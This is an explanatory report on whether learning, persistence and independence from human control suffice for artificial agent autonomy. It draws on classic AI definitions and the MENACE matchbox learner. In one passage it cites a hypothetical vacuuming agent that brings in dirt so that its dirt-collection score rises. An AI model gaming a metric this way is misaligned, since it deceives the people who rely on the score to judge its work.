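# The three-part criterion for artificial agent autonomy: learning from experience, persistence over time, and operation without human control

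## Where the three-part criterion comes from and what it claims

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a warehouse robot or a program that searches the internet for a user. Researchers call some agents autonomous, but they have never agreed on what an agent must do to count as autonomous. One answer is that an artificial agent is autonomous if it learns from experience, persists over time and operates without human control. In this report, "the three-part criterion" means this claim, and its parts are the learning condition, the persistence condition and the independence condition.

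The word "autonomy" matters in arguments about safety and responsibility. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people rise with a system's autonomy, and that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises concerns about who is responsible for what autonomous learning systems do. Both arguments depend on some way of telling how autonomous a given system is.

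The criterion has become associated with *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, 2000), but the link is weaker than it looks. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) drew on the earlier paper for a test of moral behaviour in machines and for the point that some key ethical principles look impossible to compute, because the consequences of an action have no obvious end. They took no definition of autonomy from it and gave no list of conditions of their own.

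Before crediting the criterion to Allen, Varner and Zinser, a writer needs to know whether they endorsed it or only reported how AI researchers talk. The writer also needs to know whether they held the conditions to be jointly sufficient, meaning that any system that meets all of them is autonomous, or whether a later reader inferred this. Only the exact sentence in their 2000 paper can settle these questions, and nothing in the 2006 paper does. A cautious writer will say that the criterion is associated with their 2000 paper and judge it as a claim in its own right.

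A paper on artificial moral agents (machines that weigh moral considerations in choosing what to do) would need some notion of autonomy, because once a person stops approving each step, only the machine can supply whatever moral judgement the situation calls for. Stahl's *The Problem of Autonomous Moral Agents* gives the example of the Pathfinder robot on Mars, which had to be highly autonomous because nobody could control it in real time. If a machine like that is used where people can get hurt, it matters whether it can respond adequately. Allen and colleagues give more everyday examples. Driverless trains were already running, and a credit card company's computer had blocked Allen's card during a drive from Texas to California, with no human involved until he rang to complain. They add that separate teams build the parts of such systems, so perhaps nobody can foresee how the whole will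 act. If so, designers cannot settle every moral question in advance.

Allen and colleagues used "autonomous" in an undemanding sense. They put off the question of whether a machine can be "genuinely autonomous", since people who ask it typically presume that a real moral agent acts intentionally and freely. They disagreed among themselves about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind. They wanted to engineer machines that act as if they were moral agents, and they were worried about machines operating "untethered" from their designers or owners. The Moral Turing Test, which they carried over from the 2000 paper, also assesses a machine's actions and not its inner freedom. An interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the interrogator identifies it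 more often than chance would allow.

The same paper does return to the postponed question, though. It calls for "self-governing" machines, by which Allen and colleagues mean machines that can assess whether their options are ethically acceptable. They also wonder, in a parenthesis, whether an agent that hands every harmful dilemma back to its human controllers is autonomous enough.

### Autonomy in the definitions of the 1990s

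By 2000, AI researchers had a range of definitions of autonomy to choose from, and most did not include learning. *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, a 1994 survey by the MIT computer scientist Pattie Maes, treats autonomy and adaptation as separate properties. An agent is autonomous if it decides for itself how to turn what it senses into action in a way that attends to its goals. It is adaptive if it gets better at achieving those goals with experience. Adaptation comes in degrees, from coping with small, passing changes to lasting improvement. Maes also assigns the two properties to different research problems. The first is action selection, which means choosing what to do next when several goals compete, and the second is learning from experience, which includes deciding when to stick with the best action known so far and when to try others. By her definitions, a vacuuming robot that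 chose its own route around a room but never got better at it would be autonomous but not adaptive.

In a 1995 survey, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings listed autonomy as one of four properties of an agent, along with social ability (communicating with other agents), reactivity (responding in time to changes) and pro-activeness (taking the initiative in pursuit of goals). The list does not include learning or persistence. By their definition, an autonomous agent operates without direct intervention by "humans or others" and has some control over its own actions and internal state. IEEE's *Autonomous agents*, a reference page from the engineers' association, still lists the same four properties and explains autonomy as acting without a human instruction for each action.

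Persistence came from a different source. In 1996, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* collected about ten definitions of an agent then in circulation. Franklin and Graesser noticed that one of them, from researchers at Apple, was new in describing an agent as a "persistent" piece of software, unlike a subroutine, which runs when called and then ends. They made persistence part of their own definition, in which an autonomous agent is a system that is part of an environment, senses that environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, with its actions affecting what it senses later.

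The words "over time" exclude a payroll program, which takes in data and produces payslips but runs once and then stays idle until it is called again. The program also fails the definition because its output does not normally change its later input. Franklin and Graesser treat learning as optional. Agents that change their behaviour based on experience are a subclass, as are agents that can move themselves from one machine to another.

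The 1995 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook gives the least demanding definition. It defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. This objection may not have troubled Russell and Norvig, who described the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. Their definition covers agents in general and contains no condition on autonomy.

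| Definition | Learns from experience | Persists over time | Operates without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maes, autonomous agent | No; learning makes an agent "adaptive" | Not stated | Yes: the agent itself decides how to act on what it senses |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, agent | No | No | Yes: no direct intervention by humans or others |
| Franklin and Graesser, autonomous agent | Optional | Yes | Indirectly, through "its own agenda" |
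| Russell and Norvig, agent | No | No | No |

No row has all three conditions, although the ideas were already in use. Franklin and Graesser quote a list of ten attributes from an internet mailing list on software agents, which includes "autonomous", "temporal continuity" and "adaptive" as separate items. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders similarly named interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as separate marks of an agent. The three-part criterion makes adaptability and temporal continuity conditions for autonomy.

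Later writers have sometimes done the same. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), the report of a NATO research workshop, draws on Franklin and Graesser for its list of what an autonomous agent needs, which includes activity sustained "over time" and the ability to learn new knowledge. The closest match is in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024), which discusses "self-driving" laboratories, where an AI system forms hypotheses, designs experiments for a robotic platform to run, and uses the results to form new hypotheses. This description includes all three conditions. Because such a laboratory adapts its operations to what it has learned, it can keep going for a long period without human feedback.

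Mitchell and colleagues, by contrast, rank AI agents on five levels according to how much control the user and the developer have given up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on how the surrounding program runs, and at the highest, the model writes and executes new code. They list adaptability separately, among features that an agent may have to a greater or lesser extent. Together, these sources support a modest version of the claim about usage, which is that AI researchers regularly tie autonomy to independence from human control, and some of them add learning, persistence, or both.

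### What would refute the criterion

The criterion is a conditional. If an artificial agent learns from experience, and persists over time, and operates without human control, then it is autonomous. Writing L, P and I for the three conditions and A for autonomy, the claim is

(L and P and I) → A.

This makes the three conditions jointly sufficient for autonomy, but it does not make any of them necessary. A full definition would also have to say that an agent cannot be autonomous without them. Someone who hears that researchers call an agent autonomous "when" it learns, persists and runs without human control may take "when" to mean either "if" or "only if", which are different claims with different counterexamples.

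A toy example from arithmetic is the rule that every whole number divisible by 2, 3 and 5 is divisible by 10. A critic might correctly point out that 4 is divisible by 2 but not by 10. This shows that divisibility by 2 is not sufficient on its own, but the rule requires all three tests together. Another critic might correctly point out that 20 is divisible by 10 but not by 3. This shows that divisibility by 3 is not necessary, but the rule only states a sufficient condition. To refute the rule, a critic would need a number that passes all three tests and is not divisible by 10, and no such number exists.

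Objections to the three-part criterion can be sorted in the same way. A condition is too weak if it admits systems that nobody would call autonomous. Franklin and Graesser ask in passing about a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day of each month. Such a program could run for years without anyone touching it, so on a generous view it meets the persistence and independence conditions, yet few people would call it autonomous. It is the counterpart of the number 4. It shows that those two conditions together are not sufficient, but it doesn't refute the three-part criterion, because the program never learns. A thermostat that learned a household's habits would be a more serious objection, because it would also meet the learning condition.

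A condition is too strong if it excludes systems or people that we call autonomous. Stahl calls Pathfinder highly autonomous because nobody could steer it in real time, a reason that doesn't involve learning. If a rover running on a fixed program can be autonomous, learning is not necessary for autonomy. That would contradict *Autonomous Industrial Management via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a review which states that a system without an interactive learning mechanism and an ability to improve itself "cannot be considered autonomous". It would not contradict the claim that the three conditions are jointly sufficient.

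Saying that autonomous agents need to learn does not always make learning a necessary condition for autonomy in this sense. Stone (2007), in *Learning and Multiagent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, writes that fully autonomous agents "will need to be able to learn". His reasons are practical, because the agents will have to correct their flaws and keep up with a changing world. An agent with a short job in a stable setting might manage without learning, and this would not count against his claim.

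The independence condition has a counterexample of its own, if one accepts a rather odd case. Franklin and Graesser imagine an agent whose single drive is to do whatever George tells it. George controls everything the agent does, but they still count it as autonomous because consulting and obeying George serve the agent's own drive. They admit that the case is on the fuzzy edge of the concept and that such an agent would be quite useless. Anyone who agrees with them has to give up the idea that autonomy requires freedom from human control, and I suspect most people would rather reject the example.

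The criterion alone can't establish that a system is not autonomous. If the three conditions are only jointly sufficient for autonomy, a system that doesn't learn from experience may still be autonomous. Similarly, any number divisible by 2, 3 and 5 is divisible by 10, but 20 is divisible by 10 without being divisible by 3. Concluding that a system is not autonomous because it doesn't learn requires the further claim that learning is necessary for autonomy.

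Each condition can reasonably be read leniently or strictly. "Learns from experience" might require only storing a user's preferences, or it might require lasting improvement across many tasks. Fewer systems meet the conditions when they are read strictly, so it is harder to find a system that meets all three and is not autonomous, but easier to find an autonomous system that fails one. Strict readings therefore make it easier to defend the claim that the conditions are sufficient and harder to defend the claim that they are necessary. Lenient readings do the reverse. Someone who uses strict readings to answer one objection and lenient readings to answer the next is defending two different claims.

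A defender of the three-part criterion can also respond to a supposed counterexample by accepting that the system is autonomous. Franklin and Graesser did the same with their own definition. They noticed that a thermostat satisfies every part of it, but they kept the definition and accepted the thermostat, remarking that strange things happen at the extremes. A counterexample therefore works only against people who already agree that the system is not autonomous, and whether they agree depends a good deal on what they mean by the word.

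### Independence and self-government

Autonomy has at least two meanings. In AI and engineering, it usually means that a system does its job without human intervention. In philosophy, it more often means self-government, which is acting on goals, reasons or rules that are the agent's own. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* reports the philosophers' complaint that the engineering usage blurs autonomy with automatic operation, since an automaton also runs unattended while following rules that somebody else gave it. The distinction is less clear for learning systems, which depend less on their programmers than a coffee machine does. The two meanings can differ greatly, as military usage shows. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, explains that the developers of autonomous weapons mean that a weapon can select and attack targets without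 further human intervention, not that it may choose its own strategic objectives or switch sides.

Whether a self-driving laboratory counts as autonomous depends on what "autonomous" means. The laboratory learns, keeps running and operates without human feedback, so it is a model case of autonomy for anyone who means independence from intervention. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil grant it autonomy in that sense, which they call being self-driven. They deny that self-driven systems are thereby agents in the philosopher's sense, because humans still prescribe what such systems end up doing and how. Someone who reserves "autonomous" for self-government can therefore use the same laboratory as a counterexample to the criterion, since it meets all three conditions without governing itself.

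## Deciding what is being judged and over what period

Before testing a system against the three-part criterion, an evaluator has to decide which parts belong to the system (the system boundary), which of its features to track (the level of abstraction) and how long to watch it (the period of observation). Two evaluators who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts about the same machine without either making a mistake.

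Suppose a warehouse robot gets its routes from a central server. The robot's own software never changes, but every night the server revises the routes based on the day's delays. The robot alone doesn't learn, because it only receives better instructions, but the system made up of the robot and the server does. Someone who watches for a single afternoon will see no revision and may conclude that the combined system doesn't learn either. Someone who can see the robot's movements but not its radio link can't tell whether the routes come from a program or a person, so they can't judge the independence condition.

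Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can draw many plausible boundaries around nearly any agent. For example, an agent built on a language model could be defined as the model alone or as the model together with its memory and tools.

### Floridi and Sanders on levels of abstraction

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, 2004) makes the level of abstraction central to its account of agency. A level of abstraction is a set of observables, the features an observer has decided to track. In one illustration, three people discuss what is probably a car. A collector notes that it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. A man who tinkers with engines notes that the engine isn't the original, and an economist notes that spare parts are expensive. All three descriptions can be correct, although they have nothing in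 common.

Floridi and Sanders apply this to agents because they doubt that anyone can define "agent" without first fixing a level. At a very coarse level, where an agent is anything that starts a change in its surroundings, a person and an earthquake both qualify. To rule out the earthquake, they move to a finer level with three conditions:

- **Interactivity:** the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
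- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** the system can change its "transition rules", which are the rules by which its state changes.

This list differs from the three-part criterion. Adaptability is close to the learning condition, but Floridi and Sanders have no persistence condition, and they are defining agency, with autonomy as one part of it. They also use "autonomy" in an unusual sense, to mean that a system can change its state without input, whether or not a human controls it. One of their examples is a hospital thermostat that adjusts the heating based on the room temperature and data on the patients' well-being. Nobody controls it, but it isn't autonomous in their sense because it changes only in response to input. A remote-controlled toy car with a ticking clock on board would be autonomous in their sense, because the clock changes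 state without input, even though a child steers the car.

Later writers have sometimes kept the three conditions but changed the definition of autonomy. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, cite the conditions but explain autonomy as working without real-time human input. They count a car that can drive many routes without real-time human control as autonomous, but not a robot programmed to follow a single route. Their explanation is much closer to the independence condition than to anything in the 2004 definition.

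Floridi and Sanders show how much a verdict can depend on what the observer takes into account. Their example is SmartPaint, a paint whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure beneath it. An observer who tracks only the electrical properties sees them change for no visible reason, so the paint looks autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptive. If the observer also tracks the vibrations, the paint meets all three conditions and counts as an agent. If the observer then adds a model of how the paint works, each change follows directly from the input, and the paint is no longer an agent. Few people would call paint an agent however it was observed, so the example may count against the three conditions as much as it illustrates them.

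On this account, the period of observation is part of the level of abstraction. Several of its examples assume a video camera that runs for 30 seconds. At that level a rock doesn't interact with its surroundings, but over a long enough period erosion would show that it does. For the three-part criterion it is better to record the period separately, because one of the conditions is persistence over time, and 30 seconds of video can't show much about that.

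### Michie's matchbox machine

The most detailed example in Floridi and Sanders is MENACE (Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine), a machine made of matchboxes that the British researcher Donald Michie described in 1961. It learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and always moves first. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *Machine Learning Explained*, Michie used matchboxes because he couldn't easily get time on a computer.

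MENACE has one box for each position in which it may have to choose a move, and positions that are rotations or reflections of each other share a box. Sources differ on the number of boxes. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, gives 287. Brooks counted 304: 1 for the machine's first move, 12 for its second, 108 for its third and 183 for its fourth. All the rebuilt versions he found online also have 304, and Matthew Scroggs (2015), in *MENACE*, gives 304 even for the original. Michie's own figure is the best evidence of what he built, and the machine learns the same way with either number.

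Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square on the board. To make a move, a human operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. The first bead to reach a V-shaped partition at the front gives the move, and the box stays open until the game ends. The operator then adds three beads of the chosen colour to each open box after a win, adds one after a draw, or removes the chosen bead from each after a loss.

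Because of the board's symmetry, there are only three different opening moves: a corner, the middle of an edge, and the centre. The first box starts with four beads for each, so the machine opens in the centre with probability 4/12, or about 33%. Suppose it does so in its first game. The probability that it opens in the centre in the second game is then:

- 7/15, or about 47%, if it won;
- 5/13, or about 38%, if it drew;
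- 3/11, or about 27%, if it lost.

Boxes for later moves start with fewer beads, so the same reward changes them more. If a box for the fourth move contains one bead for each of three squares, a loss cuts the probability of the chosen move from 1/3 to zero, and a win raises it to 4/6. Michie designed the machine this way because a recent choice is more likely than an early one to be responsible for the result.

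#### One game or a tournament

MENACE shows no learning within a single game, because the operator adds or removes beads only when the game is over. An observer who watched just one game would see a handful of random moves. Over Michie's first tournament against it, which lasted 220 games and 16 hours, the machine clearly got better with experience. Scroggs reports that it was drawing consistently after 20 games. Michie then tried more unusual lines of play, which beat it for a while until it stopped losing to those as well.

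An observer can watch a machine for a long time and still miss its learning by measuring the wrong thing. Brooks simulated MENACE and trained it for 4,000 games against an opponent that moved at random. Its share of wins against that opponent rose from 59% to 86%, but its share of losses against a perfect opponent fell only from 76% to 72%. A tester who looked only at games against the perfect opponent would have found almost no learning. Brooks also couldn't reproduce the quick progress that Michie reported, and he suspects that Michie chose his games carefully to teach the machine. If so, what the machine learned was partly due to its opponent.

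The verdict can also change if the observer looks inside the boxes. The rule for choosing an opening appears to change to someone who sees only the moves, because the centre comes up more often after wins. Someone who can count the beads sees that the rule stays the same (draw a bead at random from the matching box) and only the number of beads changes. Floridi and Sanders conclude that at this level MENACE isn't adaptive and therefore isn't an agent. The same reasoning would apply to any learning program whose code and stored data can be inspected.

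This is a poor way to apply the learning condition. A machine that used to lose and now draws has learned something, and finding out how it learned doesn't change that. A tester should judge learning by performance and use the beads to explain it.

#### The operator inside or outside the system

Michie both operated the machine and played against it. Brooks separates these roles by giving them to two people, Alan and Donald. Alan operates the boxes by looking up positions in printed tables, following rules that leave him nothing to decide. Donald plays against the machine, starts each game, decides who has won and tells Alan which reward to apply.

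If the system is only the boxes and beads, Alan, a human outside it, carries out every step. The boxes store the results of earlier games, but they can't make a move or update themselves, so they fail the independence condition. They meet the learning condition only if storing results is enough.

If Alan is part of the system, the verdict changes. Brooks attributes the learning to the combination of Alan's rule-following and the contents of the boxes. Nobody outside this combination chooses its moves, and Alan doesn't choose them either, because the beads determine them. That satisfies a lenient reading of the independence condition but not a strict one, because Donald still decides when the machine plays and what counts as success.

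A system may operate without human control even if a person does all the work inside it, as long as that work is mechanical. Michie later had a Pegasus 2 computer programmed to simulate the matchbox machine, with a somewhat different reward scheme, and it played both sides at about a game a second with nobody handling any beads. If that program chooses its moves without human control, the matchbox version seems to as well, since the person running it carries out equally mechanical steps. It would be different if Alan used his own judgement, for instance by quietly putting back a bead that he thought the machine would need.

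| What counts as the system | Period | Learns from experience | Operates without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes and beads | One game | Not shown | No |
| Boxes and beads | Tournament | Only if storing results is enough | No |
| Boxes, beads and operator | One game | Not shown | Yes on a lenient reading, no on a strict one |
| Boxes, beads and operator | Tournament | Yes | Yes on a lenient reading, no on a strict one |

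The table leaves out persistence. The first box can run out of beads against a skilled opponent, in which case Scroggs advises resetting the machine with more beads. To judge whether the machine persists through a reset, we have to decide what makes it the same agent.

### Whether autonomy depends on the observer

If these choices can reverse a verdict, autonomy may seem to depend more on the observer's point of view than on the machine. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises this objection about agency in general, arguing that if agency depends on a frame of reference, it is a property of a perspective and can't be an objective feature of a system. The paper instead sorts systems into three ordered classes by how they process information and reserves genuine agency for the highest class.

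The objection is aimed at Abel and colleagues, who accept that agency is relative. They argue that an observer must make a separate commitment for each of four properties of agency, including where the system ends and whether it is the source of its own actions. They call the choice of these commitments arbitrary.

Floridi and Sanders reply that a verdict can be relative to a level of abstraction without all levels being equally good. Observers can fairly compare analyses made at the same level, and they can rank different levels by how informative and coherent the levels are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data. Floridi and Sanders add that most things, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, don't count as agents at any level.

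The answer depends on what is being judged and over what period, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. A train passenger's speed is close to zero relative to the seat and perhaps 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both figures can be measured. Similarly, once people agree that MENACE consists of the boxes, the beads and the operator, and that they will judge it over 220 games, whether it improves is a question of fact.

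The reply is less helpful about which level to choose. For commercial software, Floridi and Sanders prefer a level at which the code is hidden, because users can't inspect it. A company could then end a program's agency just by publishing its code. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents, and discusses whether a designer stays responsible for an agent that changes its own programming. Someone investigating that question would want to see the code, even if users can't.

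The right choice therefore depends on the purpose of the verdict, which leaves room for abuse. A firm that wants to advertise an autonomous product could count its remote support staff as part of the system, so that nobody outside seems to be in control. After an accident, the firm could just as easily redraw the boundary. Fixing the choices before anyone sees the results makes this harder.

### What to write down before testing

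- **Purpose:** what someone will use the verdict for, such as assigning responsibility or comparing products.
- **System boundary:** which hardware, software, stored data and people count as part of the system, and whether those people may use their own judgement. For MENACE, this could be the boxes, the beads and an operator who only follows written rules.
- **Outside influence:** who can start, stop, correct or reward the system from outside. For MENACE, this is the opponent.
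- **Observables:** which features the tester will track, whether they include code and internal data, and which tasks or opponents will measure performance.
- **Period:** when observation starts and ends, how many games or tasks it covers, and what happens if someone resets the system partway through.
- **Readings:** whether the tester will read each of the three conditions leniently or strictly.

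## Judging whether the system learns from experience

"Learning from experience" can mean anything from storing a single fact to changing how one learns, so an evaluator has to decide how much the learning condition demands. Most writers on autonomy have had one of four readings in mind, listed here roughly from lenient to strict:

- **History reading:** earlier input changes later behaviour.
- **Improvement reading:** the system gets better at its task with experience.
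- **Override reading:** experience comes to outweigh what the designer built in.
- **Revision reading:** the system's way of learning can itself change.

The matchbox machine, for example, meets the improvement reading because it loses less often after many games, but it fails the revision reading because its rules for adding and removing beads never change.

### The two-copy test

According to a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, an agent's choice can depend on everything it has perceived so far, but not on anything it hasn't perceived. Write s for the present input, h for the history of earlier inputs, and f(s, h) for what the agent then does. On the history reading, the agent learns if there are two histories h and h′ and one present input s such that

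f(s, h) ≠ f(s, h′).

A tester can check this with two copies of the system:

1. Make two identical copies, including any stored data.
2. Give one copy the history h and the other the history h′. The two histories should last equally long, or a clock would pass just because more time had gone by for one copy.
3. Give both copies the same present input s in the same surroundings.
4. Compare what they do. If the system acts partly at random, repeat the procedure many times and compare how often each action occurs.

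The system passes if copies with different histories act differently. If they act alike, the tester hasn't shown that the system fails, because another pair of histories might have made a difference. To show that it fails, the tester would have to look inside the system and find that it has nowhere to store anything.

A lamp with a push-button toggle switch passes the test set by the history reading. If two identical lamps are off and someone presses the button on one, then later presses both buttons, the first lamp turns off and the other turns on, because the switch stores one bit of information about earlier presses. A robot with a worn wheel also passes, since it moves differently from a copy that has spent the same time parked. Few people would say that the lamp or the robot had learned anything. The history reading tests whether the past leaves any trace in a system, so it is mainly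 useful for ruling out systems in which the past leaves none.

### Getting better at a task

The improvement reading, which matches what Maes meant by "adaptive", also requires experience to make the system perform better by some standard of success. The tester chooses a set of tasks in advance and scores two copies of the system on them, one with the relevant experience and one that has run for the same time without it. If the experienced copy scores higher on average, the system has learned. The lamp fails this test because after a thousand presses it is no more likely to be on when someone needs light.

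Comparing the system with an inexperienced copy helps rule out explanations other than learning. A delivery robot might get faster over a year because the city built better pavements or because its manufacturer sent out new software. If those were the only causes, a copy that had spent the year in storage and then received the same software would be just as fast on the new pavements.

The standard of success should come from outside the system. Russell and Norvig (1995) argue in *Intelligent Agents* that some agents would otherwise delude themselves about how well they were doing. An outside measure can also mislead. If testers score a vacuuming agent by the amount of dirt it collects, a clever one will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. Its score would rise with experience while the floor got no cleaner. The later edition suggests instead awarding a point for each clean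 square at each moment.

A spam filter can easily meet the improvement reading. Suppose one copy of a filter gets a month of messages that users have marked as junk, and another copy gets none. The tester then sends both copies the same 100 new junk messages. If the first lets 5 through and the second lets 20 through, the filter has learned from experience, but nobody would call it autonomous for that reason. The learning condition therefore cannot establish autonomy without the other two. Ezenkwu and Starkey (2019) hold in *Machine Autonomy* that every autonomous system must be able to learn, but that not all learning agents are autonomous.

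### Russell and Norvig on built-in knowledge

Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent does not require autonomy, but the same 1995 chapter separately defines a system as autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. In a footnote, they mention that the word has also come to mean something like "not under the immediate control of a human" and say that they are using it in a stronger sense.

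Suppose a clock's manufacturer knew that the owner would fly from California to Australia on a certain date, and built in a mechanism to reset the hands at the right moment. The clock would show the right time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the manufacturer.

Their other, practical reason is that built-in knowledge works only as long as the designer's assumptions hold. They use insects to show what happens when those assumptions fail. A dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the way back, the beetle still makes the motions of plugging the nest. The later edition adds the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and then drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks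 the burrow again. It will do this dozens of times without changing its plan.

On this description, the beetle passes the two-copy test, because its past affects what it does. When it has no ball in its grasp, it makes plugging movements if it has already fetched one, and goes to fetch one if it hasn't. But when it makes plugging movements without a ball, it doesn't notice that the plan has failed.

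Russell and Norvig also describe an agent that runs on a lookup table. The designer fills in the right action for every possible history, and the agent records everything it perceives and looks up what to do. For chess alone, the table would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. This agent would pass the two-copy test, since its actions depend on its whole history. It could even meet the improvement reading if the designer instead filled in weak moves for short histories and strong moves for long ones. Russell and Norvig still say it has "no autonomy at all", because the designer has already worked out every action.

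No test of a single design can tell this agent from a real learner, because a big enough table could reproduce any learner's behaviour. A tester who can vary the design has a way to separate them under the override reading, which is to build two versions with different starting knowledge, give them the same long history, and see whether they come to act alike. The two-copy test instead keeps the design the same and varies the history. Varying the design fits the later edition's remark that, after enough experience, a rational agent's behaviour can become effectively independent of its prior knowledge.

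For example, take two vacuuming robots that each start in the kitchen if they estimate that it is dirty on more than half of all days. The designer gives one robot an initial estimate of 80% and the other 20%, and gives each estimate the same weight as 10 days of observation. At first, only one robot starts in the kitchen. Both then observe the same 90 days, and the kitchen is dirty on 63 of them. Their estimates are now:

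- (8 + 63) / 100 = 71% for the first robot;
- (2 + 63) / 100 = 65% for the second.

Both robots now start in the kitchen. After n days of shared observation, their estimates differ by 6 / (10 + n), which shrinks towards zero. A lookup table has no built-in tendency to converge like this. If a tester changes its entries for histories of every length, the original and altered versions will keep acting differently, however long they run.

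On the override reading, autonomy is a matter of degree, and Russell and Norvig don't require complete autonomy from the start. An agent with no experience and no built-in knowledge would have to act at random, so they think it reasonable for a designer to provide some initial knowledge, much as evolution gives animals reflexes that keep them alive until they can learn. Their usage hasn't displaced the weaker one, even in their own book. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, quote the later edition's advice that a rational agent should learn to make up for gaps and errors in its prior knowledge, but report that in the rest of the textbook autonomy means independence.

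### Whether autonomous systems have to learn

An autopilot with a fixed program corrects for a crosswind on its thousandth flight just as it did on its first. A wild wasp provides food for its young without help or outside control. Anyone who uses "autonomous" to mean operating without outside control will call both of them autonomous, although the autopilot learns nothing and neither does the wasp in the episode with the caterpillar. In that sense of the word, requiring learning is too strict, because it would exclude both. Russell and Norvig would reply that such systems have little autonomy, but they concede that an agent doesn't need to learn if its designer knows the environment completely. Such an agent simply acts correctly, though it is fragile.

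Some writers consider learning necessary for autonomy. Ezenkwu and Starkey list five attributes that any autonomous system must have: perception, the ability to act, learning, awareness of context and decision-making. They disagree with researchers who call robots completely autonomous for performing well-constrained tasks such as surgery or highway driving. In their view, the real test is whether the system learns to cope in an unfamiliar domain, given suitable sensors and the same algorithm.

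Ezenkwu and Starkey support this with an experiment in which researchers rewired a ferret's brain so that signals from its eyes went to the region that normally handles sound. That region eventually learned to process visual input. They conclude that one learning algorithm can handle many kinds of task. The experiment is evidence about what makes brains flexible, but it doesn't show that a less flexible system can't be autonomous.

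*Autonomous Industrial Management via Reinforcement Learning* starts from the dictionary definition of autonomous as independent and free to govern itself. It therefore calls systems that merely control their own actions automated, and notes that the Society of Automotive Engineers describes even its highest level of driving automation as "fully automated", not autonomous. It also holds that independence requires exploring unknown situations, so exploiting records of the past isn't enough. This position is consistent, but the review accepts that, on a strict interpretation, no truly autonomous system existed when it appeared in 2019. Someone who wants to tell a driverless car from a remote-controlled one needs a less demanding word, and most engineers already use "autonomous" for that.

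### Hew's argument that the designer stays in charge

Ezenkwu and Starkey would accept a single learning algorithm that never changes. Hew argues in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015) that such an algorithm keeps a learning machine under its designer's authority. He is writing about moral agency, by which he means being worthy of praise or blame for what one does. He uses autonomy in the moral philosophers' sense, in which an agent imposes the moral law on itself.

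Hew traces a system's rules back to whoever or whatever supplied them, then to the supplier of that supplier's rules, and so on. A system with several suppliers has several such chains. Under Hew's criterion, a system is not a moral agent if every chain reaches, after a finite number of steps, a human who is outside all the earlier systems in the chain. For a mousetrap, this takes one step, because people supplied its rule directly. For a spam filter, it takes two, because a training program supplied the rules for spotting junk and a programmer supplied the training program.

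Hew argues that machine learning doesn't free a system from its programmer's rules, because the program that makes the changes stays as the programmer wrote it. If a second program adjusts the first, the second program is then the fixed one. He makes the same point about evolutionary computing, in which a program breeds and culls candidate solutions, since a person specifies how it does so. He accepts that machines may behave unpredictably, but says that the people who choose to build or use them remain responsible.

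A weakness of the argument is that "supply" is ambiguous. Suppose a rover learns which slopes make it slip. Its programmer wrote the learning program, but the terrain provided the information. If the terrain counts as a supplier, one of the chains doesn't end with a human, and the argument no longer applies to the rover. Hew therefore has to consider only where the learning program came from, and credit the programmer with whatever it finds. Russell and Norvig's clock example suggests the opposite. The clock's manufacturer deserved the credit because it foresaw the trip to Australia, whereas the rover's programmer knew nothing about the slopes.

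Human adults are another difficulty for Hew's criterion. To avoid excluding them, he proposes that an adult in her "right mind" is one of the suppliers of her own rules. One chain then runs from her to herself indefinitely and never reaches an outside human. He says this only avoids denying that she is a moral agent and doesn't prove that she is one. But he doesn't explain what makes her a supplier of her own rules. A robot that chooses which corridor to explore also affects what it later learns. If the robot doesn't qualify because its learning mechanism is fixed, the same objection applies to her, since people didn't choose how their brains learn.

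*A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) gives a general version of this reply. Children get their DNA from their parents, and their upbringing resembles instructions from outside. A condition that excludes machines because someone designed them will therefore tend to exclude people too.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, answers that evolution is not an agent and has no intentions, so nobody designed humans the way engineers design machines. He proposes that an agent isn't autonomous over an action if its main cause is something another agent did. Most designed systems would fail this condition, though he thinks one whose behaviour came mainly from an evolutionary process could pass. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, likewise argue that having been engineered would undermine a robot's autonomy, even if it had every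 capacity moral agency usually requires.

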